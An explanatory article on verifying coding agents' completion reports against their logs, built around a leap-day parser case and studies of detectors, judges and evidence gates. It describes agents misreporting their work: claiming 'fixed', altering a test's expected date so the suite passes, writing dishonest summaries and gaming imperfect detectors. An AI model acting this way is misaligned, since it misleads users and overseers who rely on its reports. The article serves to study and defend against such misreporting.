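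Agents working on larger programs show a similar pattern. In 239 stages of *FeatureArc* that didn't follow an earlier failure, the agents' tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The most common cause, in 54% of these cases, was faulty logic or a misread specification.

Having a different model write the tests doesn't necessarily catch more wrong fixes. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) tested repairs that adapt code to changes in a library. Tests by the same model that wrote the repair let through 16.1% of wrong repairs, and tests by other models let through 18.7%, even though a model that misreads the library's release notes tends to write tests that agree with the misreading.

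Sion and April also found that a new session helped more than a new model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, and its own tests detected 85.1% of the 46 planted faults. A second session of the same model, which began with only the specification and saw the code later, detected 95.4%. A session with GPT-5.5 detected 85.1%, the same as the original tests. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at the task. The result also doesn't show that the new session corrected a misunderstanding, because the original programs were correct and only their tests were incomplete.

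Asking a model for its opinion is less useful than running a new test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models to judge finished implementations, and the models were right only 53% of the time.

### Costs

The most informative run missing from the leap-day log is the original test on the delivered parser, which would take seconds. Xu and Wu's reruns on the buggy code took a median of 11 seconds per repair session, about 3% of the session's duration. Mutation testing is much slower because it may repeat the suite for every mutant. A 30-second suite with 500 mutants could take more than four hours. Tools reduce this time by testing only some of the mutants.

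Extra tests also create work when they reject correct programs, because someone has to investigate each false alarm. In Sion and April's study, all the final programs were correct, but the tests from the second Claude session would have blocked 14 of 15, and still 8 after the researchers repaired their test-running program. Extra testing can also take time away from the repair. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which larger test suites prevented some bad patches but sometimes left too little time to find a correct one.

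### When nothing can be rerun

Some failures can't be repeated. A customer's server may have crashed on data that no longer exists, or another company's service may have returned a bad response and since changed. A data migration may run only once. Even if the failure could return, nobody would undo a repair on a live payment system just to see whether customers' payments fail again.

A fix can sometimes be tested on a copy of the system. Suppose a service crashed because it read the current date on 29 February 2024. The next leap day is in 2028, but a test can set a simulated clock to that date. If the company saved the failing request, the test can replay that too. These tests become less reliable the more the copy differs from the real system. Sion and April call the difference between the assumed environment and the real one the *model gap*, which tests before release can't eliminate.

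Without a usable copy, the remaining option is to wait. If a failure used to occur at random about once a month, a month without one would still happen 37% of the time with the bug in place, and three such months in a row about 5% of the time. These figures assume similar traffic and a steady failure rate. A fix is more probable if records from the incident show that the crash happened on a line where the agent corrected an error. Still, the claim "fixed" can't be settled when the agent writes its report, because the evidence that could test it will arrive later, if at all.

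## Comparing reports with logs: fixed rules, trained classifiers and language models

Often nobody can rerun anything, or there are too many reports to run new tests for each one. The remaining option is to compare each report with its log, in four steps:

1. Split the report into claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.
2. Find every log entry that bears on each claim, including entries the report doesn't cite.
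3. Check whether those entries concern the same object and version as the claim, and how much of its scope they cover.
4. Give a verdict (established, contradicted or undetermined) and name the entries behind it.

Take the version of the leap-day log in which entry 4 changed the expected date from 29 February to 1 March, although the user hadn't asked for that. The report has two sentences but makes three claims:

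| Claim | Relevant entries | Object, version and scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser handles every leap day | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | The original test failed in entry 3, entry 5 used the changed test, and no run followed the edit in entry 6. All the runs tried only one leap day. | Undetermined |
| The agent's change is the reason | 1, 2, 3, 6 | The first edit stopped the crash but left a wrong date. Nobody ran the parser after the last edit. | Undetermined |
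| All 212 tests pass | 5, 6 | They passed in entry 5, on an older version of the parser. | Established for that run, undetermined for the delivered version |

Checking claims one at a time misses contradictions between them. If entry 6 repaired the parser, it now returns 29 February for the test date, so the changed test, which expects 1 March, must fail, and only 211 tests pass. If all 212 pass, the parser still returns the wrong date. The log therefore contradicts the report as a whole, even though each sentence alone could be true of the delivered version. After step 4, it helps to check whether all the claims can be true together.

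### What fixed rules can settle

A short script can do part of this work without interpreting the report. It can detect from the order of the entries that the agent edited `dates.py` after the last test run, and from the file names that a test file changed between a failing run and a passing one. It can also collect exit codes and test counts, search for `git push`, and compare the commit the agent tested with the one the user received. On the leap-day log, it would flag entries 4 and 6 every time, with very little computation.

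These flags show which edits to examine, but not whether those edits did any harm. The script also has to recognise the relevant commands. Some projects start their tests with `make check` or a custom program, so a script that looks only for `pytest` would wrongly report that the agent ran no tests.

The other steps need interpretation. Someone has to decide what "fixed" covers in this bug report, whether the user's request justifies a new expected date, and whether any of the 212 tests exercises the reported failure. A person can do this for one report, but a language model is the realistic option for thousands.

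### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra for the whole comparison. The model receives a complete report and the log of the work before it. The categories of misreporting that the researchers had found in real sessions guide the model as it picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the log and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. The model doesn't see what happened later, such as a complaint from the user.

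For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and logs and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of their randomly sampled reports, using their own annotations as the correct answers.

*Precision* on unfaithful claims is the share of flagged claims that really were unfaithful. *Recall* is the share of all unfaithful claims that the method flagged. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high:

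F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector's F1 scores were 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones, so its macro-F1 was 93.06%. The averaging matters because unfaithful claims are a minority. A program that called every claim faithful would be right about 79% of the time here, but its macro-F1 would be about 44%.

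The counts in this table are worked out from the published percentages:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. The code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the difference, but the model given the plain request found nothing clearly wrong.

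The improvement of 12.64 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 9.71 to 15.49. The cause is less clear, because FaithDetector had both the categories of misreporting and instructions to give a verdict on each claim. The plain request didn't require the model to address every claim, and any unfaithful claim it left out counted as a miss. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories, and they warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

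The scoring excluded claims that the annotators couldn't resolve from the records, so the 93% doesn't cover them, and many claims like "Fixed the leap-day bug" are of this kind. FaithDetector also has no label for "undetermined". It uses "unfaithful" both for claims that the log contradicts and for claims that go beyond what the log shows, although a contradicted claim needs a correction and an unsupported one may only need another test run.

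Precision also depends on how common unfaithful claims are. In this sample, about one claim in five was unfaithful. If only 2% of an agent's claims were unfaithful, and FaithDetector still caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the rest, only about 44% of its alarms would be correct.

### The npm lock file

One of FaithDetector's 42 false alarms shows that a verdict can depend on background assumptions. An agent reported that `npm install`, a command that downloads a JavaScript project's libraries, had generated the file `package-lock.json`, which records their exact versions. According to the log, the file didn't exist beforehand, and the installation succeeded in the same folder. The annotators accepted the claim because npm normally writes that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never confirmed that the file was there.

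Both verdicts are consistent with the log. Npm has a setting that stops it from writing the lock file, so the log proves the claim only if we assume that nobody had used that setting. Most people would assume so, because the risk is small and anyone can look in the folder. FaithDetector's stricter standard would make more sense for a command meant to back up a customer database. A detector therefore needs instructions about which normal side effects it may assume, or it will keep flagging claims that its users would accept.

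### Judges that missed false success

An earlier study, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), seems to contradict the result for FaithDetector. It tested whether language models can detect *false success*, where an agent claims to have completed a task but hasn't. The best model did only slightly better than guessing.

Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. After each conversation, a program checks whether the company's database ended up in the required state. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani sorted these failures with a list of text patterns. A run counted as a false success if the closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no admission of failure. The patterns identified 616 false successes, 753 runs in which the agent admitted failure,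 asked to proceed or handed over to a human, and 361 unclear cases. A human check of 200 sorted failures agreed with the patterns in 91.5% of cases.

Five language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, then served as judges. Given a run, each model output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict. Together these gave a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

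The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such scores separate two groups. Pick one false success and one true success at random. The AUROC is the probability that the false success has the higher suspicion score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_false > s_true) + ½ × P(s_false = s_true)

A perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across five judges and several prompts, the best result was 0.640. A much simpler program reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to rarer ones, and learns from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, the judges scored at most 0.54 and the simple program scored 0.95.

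Confident wording partly explains the judges' poor results. Three of the judges gave runs with confident closing messages suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs with admissions of failure. Some of this gap is reasonable, because an admission is good evidence that a task failed. But the wording also misled judges. When Advani removed the closing message, four of the five judges got better at separating false successes from true ones. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.576 to 0.640, the best result mentioned above. Even that is poor, so the judges must have had other difficulties too.

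Advani also concludes that the judges had enough information and failed to use it, because Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with the full task specification, slightly below the 0.640 it scored with another prompt. But that other prompt left out the closing message, which the prompt with the specification included. The fair comparison is with the ordinary prompt, where adding the specification raised the score from 0.576 to 0.632. Knowing what the agent was supposed to do helped this judge, but not enough to make it useful.

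### Classifiers that learn style

The 0.95 on AppWorld doesn't show that the program could tell a completed task from an unfinished one. AppWorld's agents work with simulated personal apps, such as email and payments, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. Advani compared 1,425 runs in which the agent wrote "success" with 454 in which it wrote "fail", and the task had failed in all of them. The program therefore learned to predict whether an agent would claim success or admit failure, which the status field already records.

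The judges' score of 0.54 on AppWorld has the same problem. They had to assess whether the agent completed the task, and the correct answer was always "no". A judge that answered "no" with equal confidence every time would score exactly 0.5, so the 0.54 is little evidence that the judges were bad at recognising completion.

On tau2-bench, the comparison used the right groups, false successes and true successes, but the definition of a false success depended partly on the wording of the closing message. Phrases like "has been" and "successfully" help define the label and are also among the program's most important clues. Advani tested whether this mattered by removing the 30 most important clues, which barely changed the result. A version trained without the closing message still reached 0.924. However, the first test put runs of the same tasks in both the training and the test data, and the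 second probably did too, so the program could have done well by learning which tasks agents usually fail. With separate tasks, the main version fell from 0.94 to 0.83. A program trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse, reached only about 0.7.

In a small experiment with rewritten messages, the program was poor at detecting false claims. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 runs in which the agent had admitted failure, turning each into a confident report of success and leaving the actions unchanged. Every rewritten message falsely claimed success, so the program should have flagged all 50, but it flagged only 10. Advani treats those 10 as a sign that rewording can make the program give a wrong result, but the 40 it missed are the bigger problem.

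The program may still be useful for choosing which runs a person should read first, because it takes about a thousandth of a second per run. According to Advani, flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs would catch 72% of false successes with the program and 13% with the best judge. These figures aren't comparable, because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's sample and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. The AUROC doesn't depend on these proportions, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 remains.

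For bug-fix reports, a classifier of this kind would have to rely on clues like "All tests pass" at the end of a message, which honest agents also write.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies use different measures, but a rough conversion is possible. If a detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts, its AUROC is the average of two shares: the unfaithful claims it flags and the faithful claims it leaves alone. That gives 0.92 for FaithDetector and 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra with the plain request. Even the plain request did better than the best of the earlier judges on tau2-bench, so FaithDetector's design can't be the whole explanation. The studies also differ in these ways:

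| | Yang and colleagues | Advani |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three others of similar age |
| Question | Does the report contain unfaithful claims? | Did the agent complete the task? |
| Scoring | By claim | By run |
| Source of the correct answers | Researchers' reading of the records | The final database and the wording of the closing message |
| Evidence for the judge | The report and the log before it | The conversation on tau2-bench, and only a list of calls on AppWorld |

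How much each of these differences contributed to the gap is mostly conjecture. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than GPT-4o, so the newer model probably accounts for a good part of it, but neither study ran the other's models on its own data. Changing only the procedure, with the same model and data, did change macro-F1 by 12.64 points. The AppWorld result provides little evidence about recognising completion, because every run there had failed.

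The source of the correct answers may matter as much as the model. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the shop's rules forbid, and the agent pays it and writes "Your refund has been processed." The benchmark counts this as a false success because the database is now wrong and the agent claimed success. But the log confirms that the message is true, so a judge that compared the two would find nothing wrong and would lose points. If many of the 616 false successes were like this, the judges' scores partly depend on information that the log didn't contain. The same happens with code when an agent truthfully reports passing tests and a held-out test then fails.

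Judges also need to see the right evidence. On AppWorld, they saw which calls the agent had made but not what the calls returned. A judge checking the leap-day report this way would see the agent's commands but not their output. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a checking program for each tau2-bench task before seeing any attempt at it. Each program receives the conversation and the database as it was before and after the attempt. If the database can settle a question, the program must go by the database, whatever the agent wrote. The programs' verdicts agreed with the benchmark's own at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. That is much better than Advani's judges seem to have managed, but the test was probably easier, because some of the attempts were empty runs or runs with the last database change removed, and the researchers had developed their method on the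 same tasks.

### Linking claims to log entries

A judge with access to the full log still has to find the entries that matter. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that does this while a Codex session runs. It copies the session's records and uses fixed rules to sort them into messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups the records into steps, groups the steps into phases such as inspection or validation, and draws labelled links between them. A "produces" link runs from an edit to the changed file, a "checked_by" link from a change to the test that checked it, and a "supports" link from evidence to a claim. A reader can start at the final claim and follow the links back to the original records.

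A correct graph of the leap-day log would link the version of `dates.py` from entry 2 to the test runs in entries 3 and 5. The version from entry 6 would have no "checked_by" link, which is easier to notice than a missing line in a long log.

In one of the paper's two examples, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. The agent looked at how the library handles missing points only after the first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned one passing run. The graph showed which run had checked which behaviour, so a reader could see how much of the claim the evidence supported.

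Kim and colleagues give no figures for how often the links are right, and they acknowledge that the language model's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A false "supports" link could do more harm than a missing one, because a reader who trusts it has less reason to keep looking. LEDGER therefore lets readers open the original records with one click. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar graph in which every inferred link carries a confidence value and the identifiers of the entries it is based on. Like Gao's lists of evidence, the graph identifies each file by a fingerprint of its contents.

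Another way to reduce the reading is to summarise the log once and answer every later question from the summary. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 900 agent runs, but it checked whether agents had followed rules, not whether their reports were true. One rule, for example, banned emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. A small language model wrote a factual account of each run, called a ledger, without knowing the rules. The same model then used only the ledger to judge whether the agent had followed each rule.

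The model was significantly more accurate with the ledger than with the full log on four of eight sets of rules, and there was no significant difference on the other four. On one benchmark with long logs, checking eight rules with ledgers took about a fifth as much text as checking them with the full logs, even counting the writing of the ledgers. On that benchmark, the AUROC for rules that combine several facts was 0.78 with the ledger and 0.71 with the full log. A good ledger probably helps because it puts each action next to its recipient, amount or file, while the full log scatters these details among thousands of irrelevant lines.

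Nagarajan and colleagues also tried a list of tool calls extracted by fixed rules. On the two benchmarks where the logs recorded the request made in each call, the list did better than the ledger on rules about a single action. On one of these benchmarks, part of the list's lead came from an uneven comparison, because half of the logs the ledger writer read were missing their tool calls. The list did no better than chance on rules that required counting orders or adding up payments across several actions.

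When the evidence was in file contents and long command outputs, the AUROC was 0.77 with the ledger and 0.90 with the full log. A check of a bug fix most needs this kind of evidence. For the leap-day fix, it consists of one changed date in an assertion and one failing test in a long output. A ledger that recorded "updated the tests and ran the suite, all passing" would be accurate but would leave out the problem. Every later check would also miss anything left out of the ledger, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the original logs.

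### Developers' figures for their own models

AI companies release most major models with a *system card*, a document that describes the model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's card from June 2026 includes a measure of how honest summaries of coding work are. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

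If both models faced the same test, that is a very large improvement. Neither figure is comparable to the 37.24% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim, because the rates depend on the tasks and on what counts as dishonest. A rate as high as 65% suggests that the test uses situations in which an honest summary is unwelcome, such as when the work went wrong.

The same card also covers ordinary use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 886 real sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, and described six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A summary based on a skipped check can be wrong without being dishonest, so a low rate of dishonest summaries doesn't mean the summaries are reliable.

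A model can also improve on one measure of honesty while getting worse on another. In its card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed a developer's standing instructions to assert something it knew to be false. That test didn't cover claims about finished work, but coding agents also work under standing instructions.

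## Wording and accepting claims by the evidence they have

When a log doesn't support a claim, the agent can collect more evidence or claim less. It can claim less even when nobody can rerun anything.

Take the version of the leap-day log in which the agent, on its own initiative, changed the test's expected date from 29 February to 1 March. Its report could shrink in steps:

| Draft | What is still wrong with it |
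|---|---|
| "Fixed the leap-day bug." | The log has a test of only one leap day. |
| "The parser now returns the right date for 29 February 2024." | The original test failed in entry 3, and no run followed the edit in entry 6. |
| "All 212 tests pass." | They passed in entry 5, on an older version of the parser. |
| "All 212 tests passed before my last edit to `dates.py`." | Readers will assume that the tests still required 29 February. |

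The log entails the last draft, but the draft still misleads. A report therefore also needs any fact that would change how a reader takes its other sentences. This version has it:

> I edited the parser (entries 2 and 6) and pushed the result (entry 7), but I haven't run the pushed version. After the first edit, the parser no longer crashed on 29 February 2024 but returned 1 March (entry 3). I changed the test to expect 1 March, and all 212 tests then passed (entry 5). Someone still needs to run the original test on the pushed commit, and nobody has tried other leap days.

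Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of this kind include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. For the plugin that hung inside OpenCode, they suggest reporting that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a mock client, and that startup in OpenCode "remains to be checked".

Adding "should" is a poor substitute for saying what was tested. The agent in that case wrote that the plugin "should start normally" and asked the user to try again. The user could tell that the agent was not quite certain, but not that the test had used a mock. "The parser should now handle leap days" has the same fault, because it covers as many dates as "fixed" would and doesn't show which ones to try.

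Writing the narrower report also makes it obvious that the job is unfinished. When so little work is left, the agent should usually do it instead of describing what is missing.

A correction should be equally specific. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added four files to a list of six pending tasks and reported that the total had risen to 14. When the user questioned the number, the agent recounted and found ten. The four new files were genuine, so only the total needed correcting.

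### When hedging hides the work

An agent can avoid making false claims by claiming almost nothing. One agent reported that it had added a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a button on a chart, it had only imported the necessary code. A good correction keeps the claim for the other six places and says that the button still lacks its tooltip. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the user would no longer know what the agent had finished.

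Yang and colleagues propose an evaluation that would penalise both faults. It would take one fixed record of work and attach three different reports to it. For the leap-day job, they might be:

| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Overstated | "Fixed the leap-day bug. All 212 tests pass." |
| Faithful | The longer report above |
| Over-hedged | "I made some changes that may help with dates. Please test everything." |

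The work is identical, so all three reports should get the same credit for the task, but a separate score for reporting should favour the faithful one. If the reporting score only counted false claims, the over-hedged report would score as well as the faithful one, even though its vague wording leaves out the changed test, which is the fact the user most needs.

Nobody has tested whether more careful wording changes what readers of coding reports decide. The nearest evidence comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), in which people judged an AI partner's contributions to a shared task. When the researchers placed hedges on exactly the incorrect contributions, acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. When the system chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges were on real errors. Acceptance of the correct contributions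 it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, while the drop for the errors it hedged was smaller and could have been due to chance. If this carries over to coding, hedges help readers only when the agent can accurately identify its weak claims.

### Evidence records and closing conditions

A team can also make the rule part of its tools, so that an agent can't mark a job as complete without certain evidence. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, define an evidence record with six fields. For entry 5, it would look like this:

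| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | The test suite passes |
| Artifact | The date parser's repository |
| Version | The code after entry 4 |
| Verifier | The test runner |
| Result | Pass |
| Time | When the run finished |

The team lists the required claims for each kind of job. If H is the current version, an agent may close the job only if

for every required claim q, there is a record e with e.claim = q, e.version = H and e.result = pass

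The leap-day job fails this condition, because H is the commit from entry 7 and the record is for older code.

Different required claims need different checks. For instance, a server can accept a request to install a new version without ever running it. Pang and colleagues therefore ask for a second source of evidence where practical, such as the identity of the running program.

The condition's reliability depends on which claims are listed. If the agent had rerun its altered suite after entry 6 and all 212 tests had passed, the record would match H even though one test required the wrong date. To rule this out, the required claim would have to be "the original test suite passes". The record also has no field for test conditions, so a test with a mock client looks the same as one with the real program.

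Pang and colleagues audited this method at MewDesign, a design product whose company employs all of them. The audit covers 50 records on 26 issues and pull requests, created between 20 and 22 July 2026. Five pull requests reached the stage where the workflow locks an exact version for testing. Three went on to a test release, and two stopped before the merge. Once, a new commit arrived after an earlier version had passed its tests and been approved. The workflow discarded the old results and approval, and later stopped because the available checks still referred to an earlier state of the code. This shows that the rule can work as intended, but the audit had no comparison group and was carried out by the system's main designer.

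*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control* (2026) describes a similar gate that can read the work but not change it. Otherwise, the gate could repair a borderline result and then approve its own repair.

### Contracts fixed before the work starts

A list of required evidence is more trustworthy if the agent did not help choose it after seeing its own results. Sion and April propose a *verification contract*, which a person approves before any code exists. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees that a test could prove false, the evidence each guarantee needs, and any open questions.

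In one example, users may read only the documents they own. One guarantee is that no request by user A returns a document belonging to user B, whether through a direct link, a search or an export. The required evidence includes tests of long sequences of requests and a mutation test, in which the test suite must catch every fault planted in the access checks. The open question is whether an administrator may read everything.

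When the work is finished, a report lists each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. It gives no overall score, and a person decides whether to accept the work. A contract for the leap-day bug could require a comparison with `datetime` on every date from year 1 to year 9999, plus a run of the original suite. It could also leave open whether the parser should reject 29 February 2023.

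Sion and April haven't tested contracts or these reports, but their experiment offers some evidence about open questions. They gave the specification directly to separate verifying agents, and deliberately left five points in one specification vague. Verifiers that used the same model as the coding agent and started without the code often noticed two of these points, including whether an empty key was valid in a payment request. The coding agent, the verifier that saw the code from the start and the verifier from another provider all missed both. No agent asked about administrators, the example Sion and April had chosen for the contract.

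### Ranking evidence by its source

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, design a system for deciding whether an agent has done a job before anyone pays for it. It ranks evidence by where it comes from. An agent's own statement is at the bottom, and signing it adds little, because a signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true. Statements from outside witnesses and receipts from outside systems rank higher. Above them come results from a protected machine that certifies what it ran, and then formal proofs.

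In the main example, which is invented, a company offers $1,500 to repair a payment service that sometimes charges customers twice, and forbids adding third-party libraries without approval. The agent fixes the bug and the tests pass, but it adds a library without asking. It then reports, "Issue resolved, no breaking changes."

The work then goes through six checks. A language-model judge relies partly on the agent's report and approves everything. In this system, a verdict ranks no higher than the weakest evidence behind it, so the judge's vote does not count. A human reviewer also misses the library. A fixed rule finds it by comparing the lists of libraries from before and after the change, and the company withholds $200. The rule would have found the library even if the judge's vote had counted, so the example shows how the ranking works but not that it was necessary.

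The accompanying experiment is better evidence. In June 2026, nine language models judged artificial completion reports, 180 cases in all. When the only evidence was the agent's own statement, the judges accepted between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. Those with low rates were cautious but hadn't detected the defects, since no judge accepted sound work more often than defective work in matched cases with the same wording. The four judges that accepted no defective work also accepted at most half of the legitimate work. When a certified log listed the failing tests, all nine caught every defect.

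RAILS accepted none of the defective work, but this follows from its definition, since it accepts no job whose evidence ranks too low. It can also discard useful warnings. In the cases where only an informal note revealed the defect, RAILS gave no verdict, while Claude Opus 4.8 read the note and flagged all but one. An agent's statement deserves more weight when it admits a problem, since Wang and colleagues found no such admission that conflicted with the records.

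### Evidence as a target, and failures nobody listed

An agent that needs certain evidence to finish has a reason to produce it by any available route. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) searched their own catalogue of agent workflows for checks that pass when the thing they check is missing, and found 47 in code that had already passed review. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from the list of genuine sources, so it never examined a citation to a source that didn't exist. The requirement "no leap-day test fails" has the same flaw, because an agent can meet it by deleting the test.

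Training could make this worse. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded by an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. They cite a model trained to simulate tool outputs, which learned to add assurances of success that raised its scores from a judge but didn't make its simulations more accurate. Sion and April's remedy is to hide the final tests and give the agent only the inputs that failed.

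An agent can also work honestly, meet every requirement on a fixed list, and still get the repair wrong. Gao counted a repair as supported only if two named checks had passed on the final version of the code, a rule close to Pang and colleagues' closing condition. The Django patch that left `flush` broken met this rule. Four of the 12 attempts in two later rounds also met it, but all 12 failed the projects' wider tests.

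Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the same weakness in their own checks. After they repaired the faulty checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged results passed. When they tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks, 23.3% passed. The first test mostly showed that they had fixed the problems they already knew about.

A contract can also misstate the request, for example by requiring only that the parser not crash. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge this limit. Their system compares the work with the written obligation, even if the user meant something else.

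### Correct work that strict rules reject

Each added requirement can only shrink the set of accepted work. Bhardwaj and colleagues make this point about adding a language-model judge to a fixed check. If both must approve, no more wrong work is accepted than with the check alone, but the judge may reject some correct work.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a final check in simulated customer service for a shop. The check rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes, but also 16 of 92 correct ones, or about one in six. Correct outcomes made up 40% of the total before the check and 58% of those it let through. In Sion and April's study, tests from a new session would have blocked most of the correct programs, nearly always because the tests were invalid. With the invalid tests removed, two of the 15 programs were still blocked, because the remaining tests required the service to accept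 unusual passwords that the specification didn't mention. A rule requiring direct confirmation of every side effect would also reject the true claim about npm's lock file.

Rejecting a claim can still be useful if the agent then improves its work. *Coati* (2026), a system for agents that operate phones, audits each claim of completion. Over three trials, the audit rejected 61 claims. The agents then solved 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21. The share of false completions was 5.4% with the audit and 8.0% in a single trial without it, a difference that could be due to chance. One correct run failed the audit three times because the task involved six items and no single screen showed them all.

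*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of checking on coding tasks across seven models. When the harness rejected the agent's claim of completion and told it to keep working, the share of tasks solved rose by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points, though some models did worse, and the cost was roughly 1.5 to 1.75 times the usual amount. Review by a separate model raised the share by 4 to 10 points and increased the cost by at most a quarter. The study measured whether the agents solved the tasks, so its results don't show whether their reports became more accurate.

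The evidence required can depend on how much harm a mistake would do. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan simulated jobs worth between $1 and $100,000. When the evidence was thin, no jobs got through if all of them had to meet a high standard. Lowering the standard for small jobs raised throughput to 40.7%, while 99.9% of the money still depended on strong evidence. A team could likewise accept one passing test for a typo fix in a menu but require a full comparison with `datetime` for a fix to a parser that calculates interest.

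A rule can also bar the agent from saying "fixed" while still letting it submit its work. When two of Coati's audits timed out, the system reported those tasks as done. It now reports such tasks as unverified. In the leap-day job, the agent could still submit its commit with the longer report, and the user could decide whether to run the original test before merging.
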